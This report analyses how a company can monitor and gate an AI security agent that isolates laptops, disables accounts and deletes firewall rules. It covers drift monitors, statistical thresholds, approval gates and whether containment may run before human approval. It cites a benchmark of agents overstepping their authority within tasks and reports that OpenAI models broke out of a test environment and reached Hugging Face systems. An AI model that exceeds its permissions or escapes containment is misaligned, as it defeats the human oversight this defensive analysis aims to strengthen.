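| What changes | Example | Signal | Can a new threshold fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network and its normal activity | New backup software copies files in bulk, as ransomware does | More clean laptops isolated at the same scores | Sometimes, but refitting the score is usually better |
| Attackers' behavior | Intruders start using the company's own remote-support tool | Infections on laptops the gate refused to isolate | Rarely, because the old evidence no longer separates attacks from ordinary work |
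| The model or its prompts | The provider updates the model | A new version number or a different mix of tool calls | Not until the new version has its own track record |
| The approvers | Analysts stop reading requests closely | A falling catch rate on planted requests | No, and a higher threshold sends them more requests |
| The permissions | Someone gives the agent access to a second firewall | A mismatch between approved and actual permissions | No, a person has to review the new permission |

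A lower threshold can help if a new attack differs only in leaving fainter traces, but no threshold helps against an intruder who can make legitimate accounts look malicious, as in Enriquez's test of Microsoft Defender.

Changes in permissions are the easiest to detect, because software can compare two lists. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, describe a structured file that records an agent's tools, credentials, approval rules and logging. They made 33 artificial changes to the files of 13 open-source agents, such as removing an approval gate, and their software identified the type of every change. This is expected when comparing structured files, so the result mainly shows that the format can record these facts. The comparison covers only declared permissions, so if an engineer gives the agent a new right on the firewall and doesn't update the file, the change goes undetected.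 The company should therefore take its list from the firewall itself.

An agent can also exceed its authority when its permissions haven't changed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to mean an agent overstepping its authority during a single multi-step task. Its benchmark has 648 samples, of which 38% concern IT and cloud services and 6.6% concern security. It includes only samples that produced overstepping in at least two of eight trial runs, so it can't show how common the problem is. The approval gate has to stop such actions, because recalibrating thresholds comes too late to prevent them.

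### A running chart of errors

Manufacturers have long used control charts to judge whether a bad week is chance or a sign that a machine has changed. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves a set range. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to groups of AI agents, with the range estimated from a past period when the system presumably worked normally.

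Control limits are often three standard deviations from the average. Even if nothing changes, a chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 points, according to *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a paper on monitoring a production line. Waiting for two points in a row outside the limits makes false alarms far rarer but delays real ones.

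Suppose the company's auditors check 100 isolations a month and normally find two wrong. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4, so the upper limit is 2 + 3 × 1.4 = 6.2, and seven or more errors trigger an alarm. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm in any given month is only about 11%, so it would take about nine months on average to get one.

Adding up small excesses detects the change faster. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) mentions two charts that do this, including the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Each month, the company could add the number of errors to a running total, subtract three, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm set at a total of five would detect the doubled error rate in about five months on average. False alarms would still come only about once in 15 years.

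The company also has to choose the period that counts as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* recommends fixed limits for stable systems and a moving window for systems that naturally drift. A moving window makes sense for the number of alerts per day, which rises as the company grows. It is risky for wrong isolations, because a slow deterioration becomes part of the average and never looks unusual.

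### Comparing the agent's tool use

Audit results arrive days or months after an action, so the company also needs signals it can read at once. One is the mix of tools the agent uses. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing the latest 200 tool calls with a reference mix:

difference = sum over tools of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is a tool's recent share of calls and q is its usual share. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical. The numbers below are invented.

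| Tool | Usual share (q) | Recent share (p) | p × log₂(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | 70% | 55% | −0.19 |
| Look up an account | 20% | 20% | 0.00 |
| Isolate a laptop | 8% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Disable an account | 2% | 12% | 0.31 |
| Total | | | 0.21 |

Software sets the alarm threshold by drawing 5,000 random windows of 200 calls from the usual mix and finding a value they rarely exceed. An alarm set at about 0.05 would go off in roughly one normal window in 200 for this mix, so 0.21 is far outside the ordinary range.

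The alarm can go off even when the agent is right. A real wave of stolen passwords would also make the agent disable more accounts, so the alarm is most likely to go off during an attack, when analysts most need the agent. The comparison also ignores which accounts the agent disables, so an agent that disables the usual number but picks the wrong ones looks normal. *Agent Drift* (2026) partly addresses this by also comparing the values the agent passes to each tool.

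A monitor can also miss new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if a monitor counts only the tools in its training data, a run that uses none of them looks like a run with no tool calls. Any call to an unlisted tool should therefore trigger an alarm at the company.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical evaluation to future work and describe the 847 workflows in *Agent Drift* as simulated. In those workflows, task success fell by 42%, and the median onset of drift came after 73 interactions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) used a scripted stand-in for the language model. Over 200 steps, the researchers shifted its choices from mostly safe tools to tools near the edge of what it was allowed to do. The rules never blocked anything, because every call was permitted,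 but a drift score raised an alarm about 126 steps after the shift began. This is good evidence that a series of permitted actions can add up to a change no single check detects. It is a poor guide to how soon a real agent's drift would show, because the researchers chose how fast the behavior changed.

### An alarm with two stages

If a single alarm level determines when to suspend the agent, setting it low will often take the agent offline for no reason, and setting it high lets real drift continue for longer. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), written for financial institutions, separates the decision to investigate a deviation from the decision to suspend the agent.

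The software converts the agent's written reasoning into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It compares the average vector for the latest 100 runs with the average for a set of approved examples. If the difference exceeds a limit, a person is asked to review a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If the difference exceeds 1.5 times the limit, or the review stays open too long, the system suspends the agent and everything that depends on it.

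The researchers tested this in a simulation of 17 agents with artificial vectors. All ten unchanged agents stayed within the limit, and all seven altered ones exceeded 1.5 times the limit. The altered agents had moved to between 3.3 and 8.3 times the limit, so the simulation doesn't test gradual drift. The researchers acknowledge that real agents don't always write down the reasoning that determines their actions.

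The simulation's most useful finding is that the limit should be set using the same group sizes the system compares in operation. A common shortcut is to split the approved examples in half and measure how much the halves differ. For the most important agents, that meant comparing the averages of two groups of 250. In operation, the system compares the average of all 500 examples with the average of only 100 recent runs, which varies more. With the shortcut's limit, about 90% of checks on unchanged agents raised a false alarm. Resampling groups of 500 and 100 to set the limit corrected this.

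A security team should modify the final stage. Suspending an agent that helps contain attacks leaves the company less protected, and an intruder might trigger the alarm on purpose to get the agent suspended. The company could instead let the agent keep investigating and proposing changes, but require approval for every change.

### Refitting the score or moving the threshold

Suppose new backup software makes ordinary laptops look suspicious, so that isolations with scores around 0.93 are now right only 80% of the time. Refitting the score maps a raw score of 0.93 to 0.80. Moving the threshold leaves the scores unchanged but requires a higher one to pass the gate.

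If the company derived its threshold from the costs of mistakes and delays, the threshold is a probability that a proposal is right. The backup software changed how often proposals with a given score are right, not the costs, so the company should refit the score and keep the threshold. If the costs change, for instance because analysts start answering requests faster, it should move the threshold and keep the score. Doing both to fix the same errors overcorrects. After refitting, a proposal with a score of 0.92 is right about 92% of the time, and raising the threshold to 0.95 would needlessly hold it.

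Neither repair works when right and wrong proposals get the same scores. A person then has to approve the agent's proposals until the agent has better evidence.

The audit of 1,000 isolations gives no reason to refit. Of the isolations with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, 92% were right, as expected from their scores. The problem is that the company wants a lower error rate than the 10% expected at a score of 0.90.

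### Applying the audit of 1,000 isolations

The company will accept wrong isolations in at most 1.5% of those that run without approval. The audit estimated 1.8%.

| Threshold | Isolations without approval | Estimated wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the estimate within the tolerance. Auditors examined every isolation that the company would now hold and found that 8% were wrong, which is strong evidence for the change.

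The evidence that the remaining isolations meet the tolerance is much weaker. The 1.1% estimate comes from one error in a random sample of 90, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. So the audit supports tightening the threshold, but it can't establish that 0.95 is strict enough or justify loosening it later. If the true error rate above 0.95 is 1.1%, the company would need to audit about 2,500 isolations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%, because the two rates are so close.

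A few quiet months with the threshold at 0.95 wouldn't justify lowering it back to 0.90, because they would provide evidence only about changes that score above 0.95. To lower it, the company needs to audit changes that score between 0.90 and 0.95. If it found no errors, 199 audited changes would be enough to rule out an error rate above 1.5% at 95% confidence. If it found one error, it would need about 315.

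Raising the threshold sends the eight wrong isolations to analysts. Paid testers who supervised a coding agent had a catch rate of 13.6%. If analysts caught mistakes at the same rate, they would stop about one of the eight. The error rate for automatic isolations would fall, but nearly as many employees would still have their laptops isolated by mistake.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

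Conformal risk control is a family of methods that use past cases to choose a threshold and limit the chance that the choice is too lenient. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests a version that would work like this for the company:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, here 1.5%, and the acceptable chance of being wrong about it, here 10%.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Take the audited cases that score above it, calculate their error rate, and add a safety margin for the size of the sample.
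3. If the result is no more than 1.5%, try the next lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

If future cases resemble the audited ones, there is at most a 10% chance that the true error rate above the chosen threshold exceeds 1.5%. The method doesn't require the agent's scores to be calibrated. If the company also refits the score, it must use separate cases, because reusing the same ones would invalidate the guarantee.

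The simplest safety margin is √(ln(2/0.10) / 2n), where n is the number of cases. For the company's 90 audited isolations above 0.95, that is about 13 percentage points, so no threshold passes. Even with no errors, the company would need 6,657 cases. Another margin in the paper, which accounts for how much outcomes vary, reduces this to 467. The guarantee is therefore achievable for laptop isolations but not for firewall deletions.

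Kotte also gives a quick way to check whether a target is realistic. If a fraction μ of proposals is wrong and the limit is α, even a gate with a perfect score must hold back at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all proposals. If drift raised the share of wrong proposals to 10%, a gate would have to hold back at least 8.6% of proposals to meet a 1.5% limit.

Drift breaks the main assumption that audited and future cases come from the same source. When Kotte set thresholds on one collection of text and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. The tasks were extracting information and answering questions, and switching collections is a more abrupt change than most companies would see. An adaptive version also failed, but its failure is hard to interpret because the update formula, as printed, lowers the threshold when errors are too frequent, which lets more through.

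Kotte argues that when outcomes are visible only for released cases, no method can keep its guarantee under arbitrary drift. This is another reason to audit a random sample of refusals.

Setting separate limits for different parts of an action can help thresholds keep working when conditions change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) replayed recorded tool calls from six models under attack and applied stricter limits to targets and credentials than to other details. The researchers set the thresholds under one set of conditions and kept them fixed for eight others with different attacks or models. No attacks succeeded, but the system intervened unnecessarily 30.6% of the time. For the company, a similar design would check separately whether the agent has the right laptop and whether isolation is the right response.

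### Why repeated looks need a different test

The requirement of 199 clean cases holds only if the company tests once. If it examines 199 new isolations every month and loosens the threshold the first time all are right, it will eventually pass the test by luck. With a true error rate of exactly 1.5%, each month has a 5% chance of being clean. Over a year, the chance of at least one clean month is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

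Sequential methods allow a team to look after every case. One version works like a bet that the error rate is below 1.5%. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each correct isolation multiplies the stake by 1.0075, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.5075. At an error rate of exactly 1.5%, the gains and losses balance on average:

0.985 × 1.0075 + 0.015 × 0.5075 = 1

If the rate is higher, the stake tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. So the company can loosen when the stake reaches 20, without choosing the number of cases in advance.

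With this flexibility, reaching 20 takes 401 clean cases in a row instead of 199, and each mistake cancels the gains from about 91 correct isolations.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) run a test of this kind for every candidate threshold and use the most permissive threshold that has passed. A variant of their method discards old passes at set times in case conditions have changed. They compared ten methods on questions from medicine, law, finance and science, including sequences designed to be difficult. Only theirs both stayed within the error limit and kept answering in every test.

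In that setup, software checks each answer immediately, but the company's verdicts take days for a laptop and perhaps a year for a firewall rule, so an error rate can rise well before the stake falls. When the company wants to loosen a threshold, it should also count undetermined cases as wrong, because otherwise an intruder who erased the evidence would help the agent earn more freedom.

### Tighten automatically, loosen with approval

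Several designs let software tighten a gate but require a person to loosen it. One reason is that a handful of errors can justify tightening, while it takes hundreds of clean cases to justify loosening. Another is that attackers benefit from a loose gate. Marín and Chaudhary warn that an attacker may manipulate a system into relaxing its limits, so their automatic controls can only tighten those limits or stop the agent.

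*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent system that proposes changes to its own policy. In a demonstration, the system lowered the cutoff for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. This counts as tightening because the score measures risk, so a lower cutoff catches more actions. Separate code checks whether each change tightens or loosens the policy instead of relying on the proposal's description. The system must also predict a change's effect on recorded cases, and it rejects the change if the prediction is wrong. On three sets of recorded cases, tuning the cutoffs reduced missed detections from 50–67% to zero with no false alarms. Soni tested his own software on replayed data, so results this clean are unlikely to carry over to a live network.

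*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) requires two people to sign a permissive change before it takes effect, but lets restrictive changes apply immediately. It also sets a minimum interval between permissive changes so that the policy doesn't swing back and forth. The work is conceptual and includes no measurements.

Goujon's justification is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. This is wrong for containment, because refusing to isolate an infected laptop leaves the malware connected, though it may hold for a payment or a price change.

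At the laptop costs used earlier, tightening the threshold is expensive. Holding the 100 isolations with scores from 0.90 to 0.95 saves at most 1,600, by preventing up to eight wrong isolations at 200 each. It adds 2,000 for reviews and 184,000 for delaying 92 justified isolations at 2,000 each. A wrong isolation would have to cost about 23,000, instead of 200, for the change to break even. If the company trusts its cost estimates, it should question the 1.5% tolerance before enforcing it, because the tolerance makes sense only if wrong isolations do serious harm that the estimates omit.

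Attackers can also exploit automatic tightening. An intruder could set off false alarms on harmless laptops for a few weeks, wait for the error rate to push the threshold up, and then launch an attack while isolations wait in a queue. Because such a system never loosens by itself, each temporary problem can leave a permanent restriction. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that recovering from too much tightening requires a person.

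A system described as "conservative" can still favor either missed anomalies or false alarms. Marín and Chaudhary also describe a component that learns alarm thresholds from rewards, and they present its heavier penalty for false alarms as a cautious choice. The component gets 1.5 for catching an anomaly and −1 for missing one. It gets 0.5 for allowing normal behavior and −2 for a false alarm. The difference is 2.5 in both cases, so raising an alarm has the higher expected reward only when an anomaly is more likely than not. That is not very cautious if missing an anomaly could mean losing the company's network.

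A reasonable compromise is for the company to let software tighten a threshold by one step and notify an analyst at once. A named person would then decide by a set date whether to keep the change. For urgent actions such as isolating laptops, a person should approve tightening too, unless analysts can answer the extra approval requests within minutes.

### Promotion, expiry and reset

Changing a threshold adjusts how much an agent can do within one level of autonomy. Moving an action class to a higher level is a bigger step. Jarmak recommends promoting one action class at a time, by one level. In her example, hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. She also always requires human approval for some irreversible or far-reaching actions, whatever the agent's record.

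Before collecting evidence, the team should decide how large an increase in failures would make the promotion a mistake, then calculate how many cases it needs to detect that increase. Jarmak cites a practitioner's suggestion to promote once analysts approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. The figure also means little without a sample size. If analysts approve 19 of 20 proposals unchanged, the long-run rate could still be as low as 75%.

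Jarmak would also test the reviewers before any promotion to less supervision. They should be able to predict which systems an action will affect and explain how to undo it. An analyst who can't do this for a firewall deletion is unlikely to notice when an unsupervised deletion goes wrong.

The scheme for security leaders that sorts actions into five classes gives every level of autonomy an expiration date. After that date, any class above Level 2 needs approval for each action again until the accountable person renews its level. This protects against changes that don't show up in the charts, such as the departure of the only engineer who understood the firewall. The company should send reminders well before the expiration date, since a lapse during an attack would slow every isolation.

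The scheme also recommends a trigger for reviewing autonomy early, such as people undoing two of the agent's actions in a quarter. That threshold has to vary by action class. At 300 isolations a quarter and a tolerable error rate of 1.5%, the company should expect four or five mistakes, so the threshold would be met almost every quarter. The agent might propose only two administrator lockouts a year, and both could be wrong without triggering a review if they fell in different quarters, so one mistaken lockout should be enough to trigger one. In every class, the count should include only reversals of mistakes.

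An agent's autonomy should be reconsidered when its model, prompt or set of tools changes, because its old record comes from a different system. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent as soon as the provider changes the model, discard the old baseline and repeat the validation, with no exceptions for the more important agents. They also compare a digital fingerprint of the prompt with that of the approved version at every run, which catches unannounced edits.

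A full reset could be slow for the company. At 100 audited isolations a month, collecting 199 clean cases takes at least two months, so if the provider updates its model every quarter, the agent would be on probation most of the time. The company can shorten the probation by running the new version on past incidents with known outcomes. These incidents are a useful first test, but they come from alerts that the old version or an analyst chose to pursue, so they may not reveal new kinds of mistake. If the provider allows it, the company should let the old version keep acting while the new one only makes recommendations.

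### When a gate learns from approvals

A gate trained to treat each approval as proof that the proposal was right can reproduce its approvers' mistakes. Using approvals this way is tempting because they are plentiful and audits are slow.

Suppose analysts review 100 isolations with scores between 0.85 and 0.90, of which 20 are wrong. They approve all 80 correct ones, but because they are tired, they stop only three of the wrong ones. They have approved 97 of the 100, so the agent appears to be right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Software that relies on the approval record would recommend lowering the threshold to 0.85. Requiring a person to authorize the change wouldn't help much, because that person would see the same 97%.

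Once the threshold falls, isolations in this range run without review, so analysts no longer reject any of them. Analysts then turn to the next range down, where the same thing can happen again. At each step, the people who might have noticed the error stop reviewing the isolations it affects, while the record continues to look better.

Training the agent on these decisions can make the problem worse, because the 17 wrong isolations that got through become examples of good work and the agent may learn to propose more like them. *REFINE*, the alert-sorting agent that learns from analysts' past decisions, faces this risk, although its checks on a sample of closed alerts give it some independent evidence.

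The company could try to correct the approval record for the mistakes analysts miss. If analysts catch between 10% and 20% of planted wrong proposals, three rejections of real proposals suggest that between 15 and 30 were wrong. This estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones and that analysts never reject a right proposal, so it is too rough for setting a threshold.

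Thresholds should therefore depend on audit verdicts, even though there are far fewer of them than approval decisions. The approval record is still useful for monitoring the analysts. If they approve a growing share of requests while auditors find no improvement in the agent's proposals, the analysts' standards have drifted, and the company should fix the review before it changes any threshold.

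## Whether urgent changes should run before anyone approves them

Audits take weeks or months to correct thresholds, but an urgent containment action needs a decision within minutes. An agent that acts without waiting for approval will sometimes cut off an innocent employee, while one that waits will sometimes let an attacker finish before anyone answers.

### The argument for acting first

The argument for letting a change run before anyone approves it has four premises:

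1. Harm from the attack grows faster than approval arrives.
2. The company can undo the action.
3. A wrong action costs less than a delay.
4. Audits find errors before they accumulate.

Advocates tend to focus on the first, but a fast attack doesn't justify an action that fails the other three. The table applies all four to the fictional company's actions.

| Premise | Isolate an employee's laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Delete a firewall rule |
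|---|---|---|---|
| Harm outpaces approval | Often, especially at night | Often, because an intruder can create more accounts | Only if an attack depends on the rule |
| The company can undo it | Yes, apart from some lost work | Mostly, if another administrator is available | The rule yes, exposed records no |
| A mistake costs less than delay | Usually | Not for a domain administrator | Unknown until someone learns what the rule is for |
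| Audits are fast enough | Only if the number of isolations is limited | Too few cases to judge | No, a verdict may take a year |

### How fast attacks move

The best figures come from investigations of real break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in 2025. One criminal group often breaks into a network and hands its access to another, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the first access and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

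The hand-off is quick because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The 22-second figure doesn't measure how long the second group then takes to steal or encrypt anything, and it leaves out intrusions without a hand-off. An earlier compromise was the way in for 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated and for 30% of the ransomware cases.

Software can't reliably act before a 22-second hand-off either. When Microsoft Defender isolated a machine at QNET in 128 seconds, it spent 102 of them connecting the alerts and choosing a response, 14 starting the isolation and 12 completing it, according to Microsoft's timeline. That timeline starts at the first serious alert, not at the attacker's first step. Automatic isolation is therefore mainly useful for stopping what happens after the hand-off, and how much it helps depends on how long an analyst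 would have taken to respond.

Many attacks are much slower. The median time before anyone noticed an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage. In those cases, waiting 20 minutes for approval adds little to the time the intruder has already had. But an intruder who has been quiet for months may act quickly once discovered, so a long stay doesn't prove waiting is safe.

In TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, the chief executive of the security company Mitiga describes live demonstrations at a 2026 conference in which attacks using AI went from first access to control of a whole domain in under a minute. These demonstrations took place under prepared conditions, so they don't show how fast attacks on a typical company are. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures, so the Mandiant figures may understate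 the speed of later attacks that rely more on AI.

### How long approval takes

Evidence on approval delay is thinner. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgment. This is one practitioner's estimate, and an agent can do much of that work before it asks for approval. The analyst then has to notice the request, read it and decide. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took less than 40 seconds per request, even with the full context. If analysts are similarly quick, most of the remaining delay comes before they notice the request.

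That wait varies with the time of day. The security company SentinelOne, which sells automated response software, argues that people respond more slowly on nights and weekends while attacks don't slow down. The company using the agent can check this claim in its own records by measuring the time from request to decision for each shift. If analysts answer in three minutes on weekdays and two hours at night, the first premise may hold only at night. Wrongly isolating a laptop also does less harm at 3 a.m., when its owner is asleep, as long as someone releases it before morning. The company could therefore let the agent isolate laptops before approval at night but require approval first during the day.

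### Undoing a mistake, and undoing a delay

Waiting for approval can have effects that are hard to reverse, and so can acting without it, which is a common argument for waiting. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups, login systems and the software that runs virtual machines, so that victims can't recover without paying or rebuilding. If a company waits too long to isolate one compromised laptop, it may lose what it needs to repair its other machines.

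This strengthens the case for isolating laptops, where the earlier estimates put the harm from a wrong action at a tenth of the harm from delay. It doesn't strengthen the case for acting on a domain administrator's account, because there the estimates put the harm from a wrong action at ten times the harm from delay. For an ordinary administrator's account, the answer depends on which jobs run under it and who else can do the administrator's work.

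Deleting a firewall rule rarely meets the conditions for running before approval, even during an attack. If data is leaving through a connection that rule 48 allows, the agent can immediately block the one outside address receiving it and wait for approval before deleting the rule.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose malware analysis takes three days, and the company lets its agent isolate five laptops an hour. The agent could isolate all 300 of the company's laptops in 60 hours, before auditors judged the first one. Employees would complain much sooner, but then their complaints would be protecting the company instead of the audit doing so. A second limit would help, such as allowing no more than 15 laptops to be isolated at once without a person's verdict. The agent could then not isolate a sixteenth until someone had checked at least one of the others.

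### The argument for prior approval

An agent often lacks the facts that would show it is wrong. Rowe's *AI in the SOC* reports that Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant argues that information in a SOC is scattered across tools and detection is noisy. Logs can also go missing for months, or become unreadable after another company updates its firewall. Petrillo thinks people should stay accountable for both decisions and their execution.

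Someone also has to answer for an outage. A field technology chief at the software company Splunk writes in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that an AI system can't reassure a regulator or explain itself to a board, so responsibility stays with named leaders, usually the head of security. That leader may reasonably object to learning about a decision only after it has halted business operations.

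Speed makes an agent's mistakes harder to contain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that one error can cascade through connected agents and tools. A missing fact usually affects more than one decision. An agent that hasn't been told about new backup software may isolate every laptop that runs it before an analyst has finished reading the first alert. If an analyst has to approve the first isolation, they might recognize the software and prevent the rest.

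This is a strong argument when three things are true of the approver:

- **Time:** Someone is on duty and can answer before the attack does more harm than the mistake would.
- **Evidence:** The approver knows something the agent doesn't, or can find it out. An analyst who reads the same incomplete logs is no better informed.
- **Skill:** The approver can recognize a wrong action. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, and SOC analysts' catch rate is unknown.

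An engineer who knows why rule 48 exists meets the second condition, and so does an analyst who can phone that engineer. A tired analyst looking at an alert on a laptop at night may meet none of the conditions. In that case, approval mostly adds delay, and the approver takes the blame despite having had little control.

Software can also partly address the problem of missing data without an approver. It can check whether the usual logs are arriving and suspend automatic isolation when they aren't, but it can't check for facts that were never in the logs, such as an executive's travel plans.

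Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. A leader can be responsible for a policy that lets the agent isolate laptops, just as they can be for a playbook. But the leader has to know which actions the policy covers and how many mistakes to expect, because approving the policy without knowing this is like approving a request without reading it.

### Where companies and practitioners draw the line

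The proposals are more alike than the slogans. Joe Slowik of the technology company Dataminr said in a 2026 talk that security processes that depend on a person at each step can't keep up with attackers. But he also said people will still make decisions, with help from AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*. His example was a newly discovered software flaw that attackers exploited within hours, while a team without AI might have needed days to write a report on it. The example supports faster research, but it doesn't show that containment should skip approval.

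SentinelOne lets customers decide where its AI acts alone and where it pauses for a person, and the company says every action can be traced and overridden. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, the product handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. The announcement doesn't report how many led to containment or how many verdicts were wrong, so the figure is better evidence of demand for automatic investigation than of the safety of automatic response. Customers also need some basis for choosing the limits, beyond the ability to set them.

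Slankamenac proposes basing the level of automation on an action's consequences. An agent could isolate one machine with little or no approval, but it should need explicit approval for some actions that are harder to reverse and be unable to take others. He wants people to focus on setting policy and approving the most important decisions. Business leaders would name the processes that must not be interrupted and accept that, for the rest, "maybe one or two percent" of actions will be mistakes that someone reverses by hand.

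For laptops, that is close to the fictional company's own tolerance of 1.5%. But the figure is only illustrative, and it doesn't apply to action classes whose mistakes are harder to notice or reverse.

Some practitioners prefer a smaller first step. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that a team can restrict a suspicious process or stop a user from opening new sessions before it finishes investigating, and that some organizations would rather take a reversible precaution than let a possible attack continue. He wants people to be able to interrupt or redirect actions that could affect essential systems. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks similarly argues for reducing a user's privileges or asking the user to prove their identity again, because quarantining a machine is very disruptive when the alert is wrong.

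Smaller steps make the third premise easier to meet but may not stop the attack. Microsoft added device isolation because acting against a user's account isn't enough once malicious code is running on the machine. Both companies are describing their own products, and each may be right about a different kind of attack. A second identity check suits a suspicious login, while a laptop already running an attacker's program probably needs isolation.

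Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues for defense at machine speed on four conditions: context, constraint, reversibility and transparency. Requiring context brings its position much closer to Petrillo's. It warns that a company that automates its defense without a clear view of its own systems risks automating guesswork.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advise organizations to require human approval before agents take high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) also stresses that agents shouldn't have broad or unrestricted access.

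The Australian Signals Directorate's companion guide for defenders, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), allows AI to act more quickly. It suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once during simultaneous incidents, with humans overseeing high-impact decisions. It limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" and sends uncertain cases to human responders.

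The same guide recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so taken literally, this means the agent could never do it alone. The two recommendations are compatible if approving a class of actions in advance counts as approval, as it does for routine changes in ordinary configuration management. The company could then preapprove isolating ordinary laptops, but a person would still have to approve each action affecting a domain administrator and each firewall deletion.

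The advice did not become less strict over the following months. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but repeated that higher-risk activities need clear approval points, and that people must be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, so the incident isn't evidence of how a deployed security agent behaves.

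NIST's position is less settled. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, lists automated lockdown among the ways AI could help with incidents and notes that AI-enabled attacks demand a faster response. It also calls for human review and validation when AI takes part in incident response. In May 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE, 2026) was still considering how to add agents to the profile. NIST had also received more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security. According to NCCoE slides, these will inform a planned set of security controls for agents. None of these documents contains an official list of containment actions that may run before approval.

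### A temporary action that lapses

Between waiting and acting permanently, the agent can take a narrow action that ends by itself unless a person confirms it. For a laptop, this would work as follows:

1. The agent isolates the laptop for one hour, leaving it connected to the security tools.
2. Software saves the laptop's earlier network settings, starts a timer and alerts an analyst.
3. The analyst confirms the isolation, releases the laptop or extends the hour to investigate.
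4. If nobody responds, the software reconnects the laptop.

Defender's automatic isolation has a built-in release to prevent a long disruption. This limits the harm from a wrong action when nobody is available to correct it. Isolation also pauses the attack, which gives the approver more time to look for evidence.

Step 4 can undo all of this when the attack is real. Suppose analysts answer 95% of alerts within an hour during the day on weekdays but only 30% at night. Out of 100 justified isolations in each period, five would lapse during the day and 70 at night, when the case for acting first is strongest.

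The right default depends on the costs of each extra hour. Let *p* be the probability that the laptop is infected, *c* the hourly cost of isolating a clean laptop, and *h* the hourly harm from reconnecting an infected one. Extending the isolation is cheaper when

p > c / (c + h)

If *c* is 50 and *h* is 2,000, the cutoff is about 0.02. An isolation that passed the company's threshold of 0.95 should therefore continue until someone looks at it, unless new evidence has made infection very unlikely. A lack of response from the analysts isn't such evidence. If wrongly locking out a domain administrator does ten times as much harm per hour as continued misuse, the cutoff is about 0.91, and letting an unconfirmed lockout lapse makes more sense. Automatic lapses therefore suit disruptive actions best. For laptops, the company should call a second person when the hour is nearly up.

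Some temporary changes can cause harm that lasts after they expire. Disabling the customer database's firewall rule for ten minutes may give an intruder enough time to copy the data. The company should allow a temporary change only if it has examined the worst that could happen over the full period, including the time needed to restore service.

The release can also fail. In Enriquez's test, automated containment disabled every account in a small domain. If the program that ends a lockout runs under one of the disabled accounts, the lockout won't end. That program therefore has to run on a system the action can't cut off, and the company should test it by letting a temporary action expire with nobody signed in.

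Kutscher describes malware on network devices that survives reboots and standard cleanup, with some intruders staying for nearly 400 days. Isolating one laptop for an hour won't remove such an intruder, who can wait until it ends, and may warn them that someone is looking. When the evidence suggests a long intrusion, the team may do better to find the other affected systems before acting on all of them at once, unless data is leaving or damage is imminent.

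An agent that repeats a temporary action each time it expires has made a permanent change without approval. The company should count renewals across incidents and require a person to approve the second one. It should also measure how often analysts confirm actions that later prove wrong, because they may be even more likely to approve an isolation without reading when it is already in place.
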